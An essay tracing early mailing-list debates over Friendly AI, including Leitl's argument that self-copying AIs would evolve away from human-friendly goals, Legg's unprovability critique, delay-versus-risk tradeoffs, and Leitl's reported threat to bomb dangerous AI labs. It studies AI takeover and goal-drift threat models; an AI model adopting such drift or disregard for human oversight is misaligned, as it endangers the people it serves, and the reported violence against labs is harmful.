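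In standard game theory, whether an agent should cooperate depends heavily on how much it gains by cooperating. Suppose an agent gets R in each round of mutual cooperation, T in a round when it cheats a cooperating partner, and P in each round after cooperation has broken down for good. Cooperating is rational only if the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, that chance must be at least 50%. If cooperation is worth barely more than having no dealings, say R = 1.01, the chance must be at least 99.75%.

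Leitl thought a superintelligence would gain about as much from humanity as people gain from an ant colony "under a tree three streets away from our villa". He expected humans to be either its enemies or beneath its notice, and he didn't like humanity's chances.

J. R. Molloy, who had proposed breeding AIs for friendliness, objected that smart poor people go to work for rich dumb people all the time. Leitl replied, "Do you work for rabbits?" and asked what people could give such an AI that it could not get for itself. Economists would add that a party who is better at everything can still gain from trade, though that result assumes the stronger party can't simply take what the weaker one has. If people on a piece of land make goods worth 1 to the AI, and the AI could get 100 from the land without them, it gains more by taking the land than by trading.

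This argument rules out friendliness emerging through bargaining, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's proposal, because an AI with Friendliness as its supergoal would help people without needing anything in return. To refute that proposal, Leitl still had to show that such a goal would not last.

### One winner, then many copies

Leitl argued against Molloy's breeding plan on 27 September, saying that only the first AI to enter a self-reinforcing loop of improvement would matter. It would wipe out the other contestants and only then "radiate", a biologist's word for one lineage splitting into many.

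Leitl described the next stage later that day. The AI would spread mutated copies of itself across the network like a computer worm. Copying a program is much faster than adding computers, even with nanotechnology, so the copies would run short of machines immediately. They would compete, and the less fit would be erased.

If this is right, the designer's intentions soon stop mattering. A copy that uses computing power for human welfare has less left for copying itself. Suppose that one copy in a million has lost interest in people and therefore multiplies 1% faster in each round. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds, which is less than a day at a minute a round. In April 2001, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, Leitl wrote that he did not care what the AIs wanted. He wrote that if they were subject to evolutionary constraints, they would soon be big,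 fast and growing exponentially, with agendas of their own.

Yudkowsky answered that passage only with three links to the online draft of his book. The book's design implies the reply that a designed mind need not evolve blindly. Natural selection keeps whichever random variants reproduce, but Yudkowsky's seed AI would change itself only when it predicted that the change would serve its supergoal. It would therefore have no reason to release mutants that might work against that goal.

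Leitl assumed that people would breed AIs. When Molloy suggested letting them evolve, Leitl answered that this was how people would have made them in the first place, and he maintained that the method that makes an AI powerful also makes it less than friendly. Yudkowsky could reasonably reject the assumption about breeding because he was describing a different method, although neither method had produced a general AI.

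The reply also weakens the premise about mutation. Computers, unlike organisms, can copy files exactly and check the result. Copies that shared a goal could delete faulty ones long before 1,400 rounds had passed. In Leitl's own account, the winner has no rivals left when it begins to multiply, so whether it multiplies at all depends on its goals. Yudkowsky's speculative Sysop, which Leitl condemned on moral grounds, could presumably also prevent competition among copies.

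None of this shows whether the copies would keep their goals, because the dangerous changes may be the deliberate ones. A seed AI by definition rewrites itself, and each new version may be harder to understand than the version that approved it. If every redesign had a 99.9% chance of leaving the goals intact, independently of the others, the goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns.

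Wanting to keep a goal surely helps an agent keep it. In the comments on Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post, the author says he would never take a pill that made him think it good to kill people for his own interests. But he would have to know what was in the pill to refuse it. Yudkowsky's reply gives the AI a motive to preserve its goals, but Leitl could fairly ask how it would acquire the ability to do so.

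### Growth through unexplored complexity

By June 2002 Leitl had a second argument, which did not depend on copies or competition. It survives in a message of 9 June, where Yudkowsky quoted him at length and answered point by point. Leitl held that any seed AI that took off would by default become a "Blight", the malignant superintelligence of a Vernor Vinge novel. He said its growth would cross "giant, yet uncharted expanses of complexity" by a route no human could know, yet Yudkowsky claimed he could always constrain it. Leitl asked how anyone could work backwards from the mind they wanted to a starting point simple enough for "a few monkeys" to write down.

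This fits awkwardly with the first argument, in which Leitl predicted fairly confidently what the AIs would turn into. The two are compatible if most routes end badly for people and nobody can identify one that doesn't. But the claim that most routes end badly needs its own support, which Leitl takes mainly from evolution. Ignorance of the route is by itself a reason to be uncertain about the outcome, not to treat extinction as the default.

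Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed to constrain the unknowable. He accused Leitl of making up the requirement to get a "proof" that Friendly AI was impossible. A Friendly AI, he wrote, "is made more of 'will' than 'won't'". A list of prohibitions fails in the first situation its writers did not foresee, and a growing mind would meet many such situations. A mind with a will to do good could apply it in situations its programmers had never imagined. This answers the demand that programmers map the AI's whole course in advance, but they still have to give the AI the right will at the start, and the AI still has to keep that will.

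Yudkowsky agreed that working backwards to a starting point would be very hard if he were writing an ordinary program. But he thought creating a mind was different, because the mind could help by catching the programmers' mistakes, "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake". An AI that wants exactly what its programmers wrote will find nothing wrong with a badly worded goal. It will treat such a goal as an error to report only if the programmers have already got the most important part right, by making it want what they meant.

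Leitl also saw a problem with having an AI learn its ethics from people. He argued that fixed rules would lead to stagnation, while rules that could change would be subject to pressure and drift, leaving people "just as screwed" in the long run. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl had misread him. He meant that the AI would examine its programmers' moral judgments to work out the process that produced them, then adopt that process, which could keep improving its own conclusions.

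That deals with stagnation, but it deals less well with drift, since a process that can improve its conclusions can also make them worse. When Leitl asked how the AI's ethics would develop over the long run, Yudkowsky said that he didn't know, and that his responsibility was to make sure things developed as well from a Friendly AI as they would from any human or group of humans. This standard is reasonable because human values drift too, but it leaves open whether the AI would stay friendly.

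In 2000 Leitl offered a reason to think that no advance in understanding would help keep a runaway AI friendly. He argued that an advanced intelligence is useful because people can't predict what it will do. If they could, a simple algorithm could do its work. The comments on *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, contain a good reply, which is that people can know something important about an output they can't predict. Someone who writes a chess program may have no idea which move it will make, but can probably prove from the source code that the move will be legal. However, the rules of chess are easy to state exactly, and nobody has stated the good of humanity that way.

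Richard Loosemore raised a broader version of Leitl's worry on SL4 in August 2006. In a message reprinted in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he wrote that the problems mathematics can solve have always been a tiny corner of the space of all possible systems, and that many people think mathematics will never solve the rest. He was right about systems in general, but engineers can deliberately choose systems that their methods can handle. No one knows whether any self-improving mind is among those systems.

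### Shane Legg on proof

By then Yudkowsky had set himself a target in that same area. In January 2005, he divided the problem into four parts in *Technical definitions of FAI*.

1. Specify a class of invariants, properties that a self-improving system would provably keep through every change to itself.
2. Design a system that proves to itself that it will follow a given invariant.
3. Find a reliable way of translating a human intention into an invariant.
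4. Intend something good.

The first two amount to the question that Leitl's copies had raised, and Yudkowsky was presenting them as work still to be done.

Shane Legg, a doctoral student who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, attacked the idea in two 2006 blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" on 9 September and "Unprovability of friendly AI" on 15 September. A reader restated the argument in a comment on Nintil's post. According to the reader, nobody can prove that a powerful AI is safe, because the proof would have to include a proof that the AI is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules that out. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

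Legg had published a similar theorem about programs that learn to predict sequences. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he showed that mathematical analysis of such programs runs into incompleteness beyond a moderate level of complexity. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

- Take any predictor. A program only slightly longer can run it and then output the opposite of whatever it predicts, so the predictor never learns that sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.
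- Suppose somebody could prove that a particular predictor was this powerful. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that succeeded, and print the predictor it described.
- That predictor would have a short program after all, so it would be simple, which contradicts the first step. Very powerful predictors exist, but past a certain point nobody can prove of any particular one that it is that powerful.

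The theorem is about prediction and does not mention friendliness. Nintil, whose author was himself pessimistic about provably Friendly AI, calls Legg's argument about friendliness a separate proof sketch that in the end "wasn't solid".

The reader who restated the argument also suggested a way around it, which is to assume that the AI is powerful and try to prove that, if so, it is safe. No theorem about proving power rules this out. He added that people are rarely certain that anything they build is secure. He had no proof that his laptop would not burst into flames, yet he was fairly sure it wouldn't, and he would be impressed by the same level of confidence in an AGI. Nintil offered the example of bridges, which engineers design for perhaps 1.5 times the expected load, but doubted that this approach would carry over, since a superintelligence might alter its own safety margin.

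Defining Friendliness may be a more serious obstacle than incompleteness. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite Legg's two posts to argue that formalizing Friendliness is subtler than it looks. They add that a proof might also have to describe the physical environment, and physics has no complete and consistent theory for doing so.

Later impossibility theorems also depend heavily on their definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) counts a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. No system can be all three, because any safe and trusted system will fail at some task that a human can provably solve. But an AI that failed a few such tasks could still be as powerful as Leitl feared, and one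 that never made a false claim could still do harm. The paper notes that real deployments may use more practical definitions.

### Proof, guarantees and odds

The lack of a proof that an AI will be friendly does not mean that it will probably be unfriendly. A commenter on *Nonsentient Optimizers* thought that Yudkowsky would never get a mathematical demonstration that his AI would not turn the universe into paperclips, but that it might be easy enough to show that this was unlikely, just as he was unlikely to kill himself.

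A proof of friendliness would not guarantee a friendly AI either. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's approach, points out that such a proof may be wrong, or may be correct but use a bad definition of friendliness. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes proofs that use repeated checks to make error unlikely rather than impossible. If a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each independent check, it has less than one chance in a million of passing 20. This method could make the risk of error very small, but only for a property that somebody has managed to define.

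Goertzel and Pitt thought that no method could guarantee a Friendly AI but that developers could make one "significantly more likely than not". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that safer AI is the best anyone can hope for, but concludes that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. The disagreement is partly about what would happen otherwise. A 90% chance of survival is terrible compared with never building the machine, but rather good if somebody else is about to build one that gives humanity a 10% chance.

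Legg came to reason in the second way. In 2008, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he warned that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was pass or fail, not graded on a curve. Legg still wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He had doubts about proof, but still thought effort could help. Another commenter, less strict than Yudkowsky, then told Legg that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success would count as a design for Friendly AI, though maybe not a very good one.

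Leitl went much further than Legg and claimed that nobody could make a runaway AI even likely to be friendly. Goertzel and Pitt attribute a similar view to the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that a vastly superhuman mind would be extremely unlikely to care about people, given how humans exploit less intelligent creatures. A theorem that friendliness can't be proven would not support a claim this strong. The claim needs a reason why caring minds would be rare or would not last, and Leitl's reason was selection among imperfect copies.

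Yudkowsky's general answer to people who called Friendly AI impossible, which Yampolskiy quotes, was that their claim covered every design anyone would ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. That is a good reason to keep looking for a counterexample, but he had none to show Leitl, and neither of them could say how often a mind that rewrites itself would keep its original goals.

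## Whether to hurry, to wait or to upload humans first

In March 1999, two years before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent AI might well kill everyone, but he wanted to build it soon because waiting looked more dangerous. He told the Extropians list that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "*real soon*, we're dead meat". He feared nanowar, a war fought with weapons that nanotechnology would make possible, and he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. Den Otter (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted his dates and then disputed what followed from them.

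| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first superintelligence | 2025 | 2040 |

In both columns, the war comes before the AI. By Yudkowsky's own central estimates, AI would arrive at least five years too late unless a project moved unusually quickly. He was therefore not "picky" about which kind of Singularity he would accept. In a passage quoted by another list member, Billy Brown, Yudkowsky called how superintelligent minds would treat us "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought this chance was about ten times as large as the chances of all other happy outcomes combined.

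A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes more of Yudkowsky's message. He wrote that, from an altruistic perspective, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, except that a longer wait gave humanity more chances to wipe itself out. His case for speed therefore depends on how large that risk is, and his forecast was poor, since 2015 passed without a nanowar.

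Brown also wanted to hurry, but his reason was that more people would die the longer "practical immortality" took to arrive. He thought people would probably cope with nanotechnology even without an early AI, and he saw little danger in AI itself. If self-improvement was easy, he expected an AI to move on to something so exotic that it would not care about our atoms. If it was hard, he expected a society of transhuman minds rather than a single invincible one.

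### Den Otter's plan to go first

Den Otter, unlike Yudkowsky, thought superintelligence was a far greater danger than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and compared a superintelligence, which both men called a Power, to God against "monkeys with fancy toys". He thought people could at least flee from nanotechnology. He proposed a spacecraft, perhaps based on a scaled-up version of an existing plan for reaching Mars, that could support its passengers for ten years or more while research on uploading continued on board.

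He argued that nobody could run from a Power, and that any Power other than oneself was unpredictable, including an uploaded human. He would rather have no Singularity than one that left him at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", so he thought a rational person would delay it "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

Yudkowsky answered within hours that this advice fails as soon as more than one person follows it. If everyone wants to be the only Power, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else. The average person's chance of winning is then one in six billion, and he thought nobody's chance could exceed one in a hundred. He also expected AI to become possible long before uploading, and argued that delay would make a deadly war more likely. Even the winner might change so much that nobody could tell it had once been human. He concluded that den Otter would do better to create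 an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of the relative odds of a hostile and a benevolent AI.

The reply is a strong argument against den Otter's plan but a weaker one for building the AI. An AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone leaves a 10% chance of survival, ten times what even the best-placed individual could expect under den Otter's plan. But someone who thought, as Leitl did, that a runaway AI would almost certainly be lethal would put the chance of survival below 1% with either choice, and would want neither.

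Michael Lorrey argued that somebody has to upload first, and that nobody ever will if everyone guards against even one Power getting ahead of them. He suggested screening the candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that the most dangerous candidates would beat the tests or bribe the testers, and that even a sincere altruist might turn into a genocidal Power after uploading. He proposed that a small group pool its money and brainpower and upload all its members at the same moment, though he had "no idea what would happen next".

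Yudkowsky said he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over any human, including himself, because he knew how its motives worked. He also predicted that if den Otter ever became rich enough to proceed alone, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories".

Yudkowsky had raised another objection earlier in the dispute, in September 1998, when den Otter wanted to reach superintelligence by gradually enhancing and uploading people. Yudkowsky said that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. If so, putting humans first would only postpone the problem. The delay might still help, since the people who eventually faced the problem would be more capable, but Yudkowsky trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

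In July 1999 Yudkowsky and den Otter argued over how long anyone would have to hold the other technologies back. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, but didn't expect the average person to be able to upload until 2060. A simultaneous Singularity would therefore require den Otter to prevent nanowar for 45 years and AI for 40, and to keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that he only had to wait for the first wave of uploads, which reduced the figures to 25 years for nanowar and 20 for AI. These figures are correct, but they depend on leaving out nearly everybody else. He thought the task "still very hard, but feasible", and added that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI would not be all that difficult.

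### Thirty percent against a tenth of one percent

Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument on 12 March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He now proposed the Sysop, an AI whose instructions would include giving den Otter the chance to upload and upgrade himself. He thought a team could realistically build one before 2015, but that nobody could upload a thousand people at once by then.

Den Otter and Yudkowsky both thought that an AI's motives were a coinflip and that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind. Den Otter called the gamble "Russian roulette" and wanted to keep AI for desperate situations, such as grey goo, a runaway mass of self-copying nanomachines, already consuming the planet. He thought Yudkowsky's research could continue, but that the final steps should wait until it was clear that uploading and escape into space would fail.

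On 14 March Yudkowsky gave the Sysop at least a 30% chance of working, and gave any particular person no more than a 0.1% chance of succeeding by uploading without a Sysop. He said that only the comparison between these two numbers mattered. The next day den Otter asked where the figures came from, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air".

Yudkowsky did have an argument for the 0.1%. Suppose a thousand people upload together, and attack is easier than defense. They fight until one is left, and since nothing distinguishes them beforehand, each has one chance in a thousand of surviving. Den Otter accepted this "if there can be only one", but he thought the uploaded minds might find some cleverer arrangement. Yudkowsky had already argued that, to be safe from each other, the thousand would have to create something that divided the resources and kept the peace, which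 would be a Sysop. "In a way yes, for the time being anyway," den Otter replied, though he wanted to discuss how intelligent it should be. The point that the uploads would need a Sysop is Yudkowsky's best in the exchange, and it does not depend on either number.

His defense of the 30% is less convincing. On 18 March Yudkowsky said that any figure from 10% to 70% was reasonable. He thought that anyone who gave a higher one would be ignoring how much was unknown, as well as the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations, and that a lower one would require definite knowledge that nobody had. But an estimate can be low without such knowledge, because the probabilities of several uncertain steps can multiply to a small number, as Finney's list of assumptions would show that October.

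Yudkowsky then added the stakes. The AI offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, roughly one person's equal share of the Solar System. Uploading offered between one chance in a billion and one in a thousand of getting 10⁵⁶, roughly all of it. Uploading therefore yields more expected particles, at least 10⁻⁹ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁴⁷, compared with at most 0.7 × 10⁴⁷ for the AI. Yudkowsky's conclusion in favor of the AI needs another premise, which he had supplied five days earlier when he argued that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. Den Otter more or less granted this, saying he would take a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System over one chance in six billion of owning everything.

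Den Otter did not accept that these were his real odds. He thought that his rivals were a small financial and technical elite, most of whom did not understand what their machines could do, and that gradual uploading through neural implants might be easier than Yudkowsky supposed, "just fancy neurosurgery, really". He also thought that even 0.1% control over the outcome was better than none.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

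That same month, the wider public heard a more drastic proposal. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned readers of Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". Bill Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He traced his alarm to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference.

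Joy argued that these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and small groups could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials. He wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous ones by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Governments would verify this through inspections like those for biological weapons, and scientists would refuse such work under a code of ethics.

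The Extropians took the publicity as seriously as the proposal. Den Otter cited an online poll about Joy as a sign that people were "duly getting worried", and warned Yudkowsky that his own web pages were bound to frighten many more. After Joy spoke at a symposium in April, one subscriber described him as the only panelist on the anti-technology side. Another objected that Joy seemed to think only some technology was bad.

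Even den Otter, who had the most to gain from a delay, did not support relinquishment in general. In the remark Yudkowsky used to reopen their debate, den Otter said that stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable, because "nature's default death sentence is still upon us". He wanted AI held back only until he could upload himself, whereas Joy was asking everyone to accept a limit indefinitely.

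Yudkowsky worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI, and Dan Fabulich asked on 13 March what such a law would forbid. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugger, a tool for finding errors in programs. Fabulich asked whether the law would ban all debuggers or only smart ones, and whether it would ban compilers that optimize themselves. He also thought that someone could find an AI by brute-force search once computers were big enough. He was right that no clear line separates ordinary software from the early stages of a seed AI. But a law could limit something easier to see, such as the very large computers that his brute-force search would need.

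### Leitl's nuclear threat

Leitl went further than Joy that September. He wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat, and compared himself to the Peacers in a Vernor Vinge novel, who suppress dangerous technology by force.

On 29 September, in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people running the facility. He asked whether Leitl would still bomb them if they understood enough to create an AI, had worked hard on Friendliness, and believed the odds were as good as they would ever get. He argued that voting and laws make sense for decisions that people face repeatedly, but that one group would create one mind, once. Everyone else could do no better than trust the engineers, he thought, because knowing how to build an AI was a better qualification than being able to use force,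 and more politics and coercion would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. He named Drexler and Fabulich among the people he would trust.

Less than an hour later Yudkowsky corrected himself. He said he trusted the good intentions of the engineers, but the engineers also needed competence, and he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever came first.

He needed that correction because, by his own later argument about improving hardware, success in building an AI is poor evidence that its builders can make it Friendly. In September he limited his trust to teams with "a basic concern with Friendly AI", which helps, but nothing ensured that such a team would build an AI first. Samantha Atkins, who also rejected the threats, made this point on 30 September when she asked why, with many teams trying, one with "white hats" would get there before one with black or gray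 hats.

Leitl defended his threat by comparing the researchers who would be dead if he was wrong with the "millions of lightyears of planets full of dead people", aliens included, that would result if they were wrong. Yudkowsky replied on 1 October that this left out the possibility that Leitl would destroy the project that would have saved everyone from grey goo, and commit deliberate murder as well. He also argued that the same rule would allow anyone who distrusted uploads to kill the people working on them, and would give Yudkowsky himself the right to kill Leitl for slowing down AI.

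Suppose that 100 people each decide for themselves whether to attack a harmless laboratory, and that each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a threat. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Philosophers now call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Leitl answered the same day that an attacker should get "second and third and fourth opinions", which would help only if everyone waited for them. He accepted that errors would occur and did not exempt himself from attack. He said his rule covered only technologies that could end the world, and that genetically modified crops were nowhere near that scale. As a less violent measure, he wanted to move as many people as possible into self-sustaining habitats in space. These would protect them from grey goo and biological weapons but not from a superintelligence, so he rated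 runaway AI as the worse danger.

Brian Atkins thought the whole discussion pointless because no "Turing Police" (a name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*) existed to control AI. Leitl replied, in a message that Brian Atkins quoted on 2 October, "Perhaps there should be one." He admitted that the argument had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". But he said he was no good at politics, and he did not expect the threat to become relevant for two to three decades, or until sometime between 2020 and 2030. In the meantime, he asked the Singularity Institute to reconsider whether it would end up with what it was trying to build, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms.

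Brian Atkins said that the institute had no such plans, and that Leitl's own field, molecular circuitry, posed a problem because it might give everyone the computing power to evolve an AI. On 4 October Leitl compared this work to recombinant DNA, which can save a child from leukemia or help someone make a weapon out of Ebola. The comparison is fair, but Yudkowsky could have said the same about much of AI research. It also shows how hard it would have been to decide whose laboratory counted as a threat.

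Samantha Atkins objected to the fear behind the proposal, telling Leitl that an attitude based on nothing but fear was "more poisonous than what you fear". He asked what could be more poisonous than the death of most human beings. She answered on 5 October that this was exactly what she wanted to avoid, and that frightened people choose measures that don't get them what they want and have nasty consequences of their own. She preferred to offer researchers and the public a vision of the future that they would want to work toward, and enough openness to catch dangerous projects early. She did not rule out safeguards, but wanted to exhaust positive means first.

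Leitl replied that relinquishment does not work for long, and that he was not proposing it. He wanted to cull only "the most dangerous branches" of research, by force of law, until humanity had passed its period of vulnerability. Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could say when this period would end. She thought people would stay very vulnerable until everyone had a secure backup copy. Leitl also suggested identifying brilliant but disturbed people early and locking them up. Atkins said this would not work, because people who are not sick also make extremely dangerous decisions.

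Samantha Atkins thought the safest course was for humanity itself to become the superintelligence. Leitl was "all for it", because he thought self-enhancement that started from a human mind would conserve compassion "at least for the few steps". Den Otter also wanted a human to go first, but he trusted no other human and wanted to go first himself.

### Slowing the careful first

By June 2002 Leitl had sketched a scenario in which humans would go first, which Yudkowsky recounted from an online chat. A small group of uploads would hold off making themselves more intelligent while they scanned a few million people, suspended the copies and distributed them across the solar system. Only then would the uploads start enhancing themselves. All this had to happen before anyone built an AI. Yudkowsky asked how there could be enough computing power to upload millions of people without anyone using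 some of it to create an AI in a basement. Leitl later told the list that this was only a sample scenario.

Yudkowsky argued more generally that an attempt to hold back AI research would stop nonprofit and university groups before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. If so, a partly effective ban would leave the research to the people least likely to work on Friendliness.

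This is plausible for appeals to conscience, which affect only conscientious people. It is less clear for a law enforced by inspectors, since a large company may be easier to find and punish than a small academic group. The less careful groups may also depend on what the careful ones publish, so slowing the careful groups could slow the others too. Yudkowsky offered the order as a general pattern and gave no examples.

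Yudkowsky also demanded a concrete alternative. Leitl said that people could considerably influence when a takeoff began and how violent its early stages were. In his model, separate centers of exponential growth appeared in a world that otherwise changed slowly, and people could influence both the number of centers and the strength of the feedback. Yudkowsky asked what would have this effect in the real world, an "Act of Congress" or a magic wand. Leitl conceded, "I don't have a specific scenario." He thought enforcing a ban was a separate issue that people could address in due time, but Yudkowsky called enforcement the crux of the entire issue.

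He was right that an unenforceable ban was a poor plan. Public regulation, which Bill Hibbard would soon propose, was at least a possible alternative. But the lack of a good alternative did not make the original plan safe. If Leitl was right that a seed AI would destroy local life by default, building one quickly was worse than having no plan.

In a later interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky still said that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By then, however, he wanted more care about publication. He imagined a well-paid Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work on parts of the problem without each paper bringing the end of the world closer, but he saw roughly zero hope of it happening.

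### What a delay costs

Everyone in these arguments was weighing time against risk, but nobody had worked out how much of one was worth how much of the other until Nick Bostrom, who belonged to the same circle, did so in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He had already argued in 2002, in a passage that *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes, that getting superintelligence early was desirable. He reasoned that it could shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defenses, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument about which technology should come first resembles Yudkowsky's.

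The 2003 paper begins with figures that seem to favor speed. Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time, and he estimated that every second of delay in settling those stars loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ a second.

Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and counts everyone who might ever live, should accept delay if it makes extinction less likely, despite the apparent case for hurrying. Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only its beginning. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk would then be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. A 20-year delay would lose only one part in 50 million of that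 future, so the utilitarian would break even if waiting raised the chance of survival from 50% to just 50.000001%.

The satirical post attacks a related use of such numbers. It multiplies 10⁵² future lives by a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them to get a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, it concludes that donors should spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build friendly AI. This is a fair warning against relying on tiny invented probabilities. Bostrom's comparison is stronger because the number of future lives appears on both sides and cancels. It requires only that the future be very long compared with the delay.

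But by his result a utilitarian should wait only if waiting lowers the total risk, and waiting may add risks of its own. Suppose that nanowar or something like it has a 2% chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity's chance of surviving 20 years is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If an AI built now would have a 50% chance of turning out well, one built 20 years later would need at least a 75% chance for the wait to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky was already reasoning this way in 1999, when he did not care about ten thousand years of delay as such, but he and den Otter disagreed about the risks.

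The answer changes if only people who already exist count. In March 2000 Yudkowsky had reminded den Otter that 150,000 people die every day, and another subscriber, who wrote as Technotranscendence, listed ordinary death, such as in a car accident, among the catastrophes to consider. At 150,000 deaths a day, a 20-year delay means about 1.1 billion deaths, or 18% of the six billion people then alive, ignoring deaths among those born later. Suppose a good superintelligence would give everyone still living an extremely long life. Even with no risk of nanowar, waiting 20 years would then have to raise the chance of success from 50% to about 61% to break even. A total utilitarian would need only a tiny improvement. Bostrom drew the same distinction in 2003. If only existing people count, safety still matters, but so does speed, because people have to live long enough to benefit.

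Den Otter wanted to wait, even though he cared about his own survival above all and so had a personal reason to hurry. His position was consistent because he expected uploading to leave him in control and did not expect that from an AI. Cryonics also makes waiting less risky for anyone who believes it will work.

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the interests of existing people in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". He rejects den Otter's comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, it is often in the interests of people now alive to accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Under many assumptions it is best to get the system ready quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Den Otter had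 also wanted the research to go ahead and the final steps to wait, but he would have used the pause to upload himself.

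## Libertarian objections to an AI that governs everyone

Den Otter wanted to become the first superintelligence. In July 1999, months before Yudkowsky offered him the Sysop, den Otter argued that any rational superintelligence would want control, and that total control was even better. Max More raised a libertarian objection on 28 July, writing that he did not think total control desirable, "even if it were me who had that total control".

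More's reasons were mostly economic. He thought den Otter was treating other people's abilities as a disadvantage, and said that by the same reasoning parents should keep their children ignorant. He expected everyone to gain from Africa's ideas, goods and services if it became rich, and superintelligences to gain from uploaded humans in the same way. He called omnipotence a fantasy that belonged in religion. Den Otter replied that a mind able to expand at will could build more computing modules instead of looking for partners. Yudkowsky quoted this on 1 August and wrote, "No argument here." They were probably right on this point, since trade would not protect people whom a superintelligence didn't need. Later critics of the Sysop needed objections that would still apply to a very powerful and kind ruler.

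Almost everyone in the dispute claimed to favor liberty. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) had introduced the Extropians to Observer readers as libertarians who wanted to privatize the oceans and the air. Yudkowsky signed his messages in 1999 with "Voting for Libertarians". In February of that year he told the list that a government violates his freedom when it stops him from making choices he knows to be right, and that freer societies prosper because more of their choices rest on knowledge. He saw the Sysop as a way to prevent coercion.

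### Samantha Atkins and the "Pax SysOp"

In September 2000 Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop might let someone create a child only if the child would have enough computing resources to live at a reasonable speed until the end of the universe. He worried that people whose minds ran a million or a billion times faster than ours, and who still wanted children, could otherwise use up the Solar System within hours.

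Samantha Atkins replied on 14 September that nobody could turn the Solar System into people in a few hours, however fast they thought, because moving and processing matter takes time. She also objected that the Sysop would have to settle conflicts between beings whose lives it had never experienced. If its makers trained it until it understood people well, it might acquire some of their troubling traits. Its makers would also choose its first goals, and people might find out too late that some were dangerous or self-defeating. Atkins expected that some people would never want to live inside a computer, and she was not sure how the Sysop could establish its "Pax SysOp" without "doing violence to at least parts of humanity".

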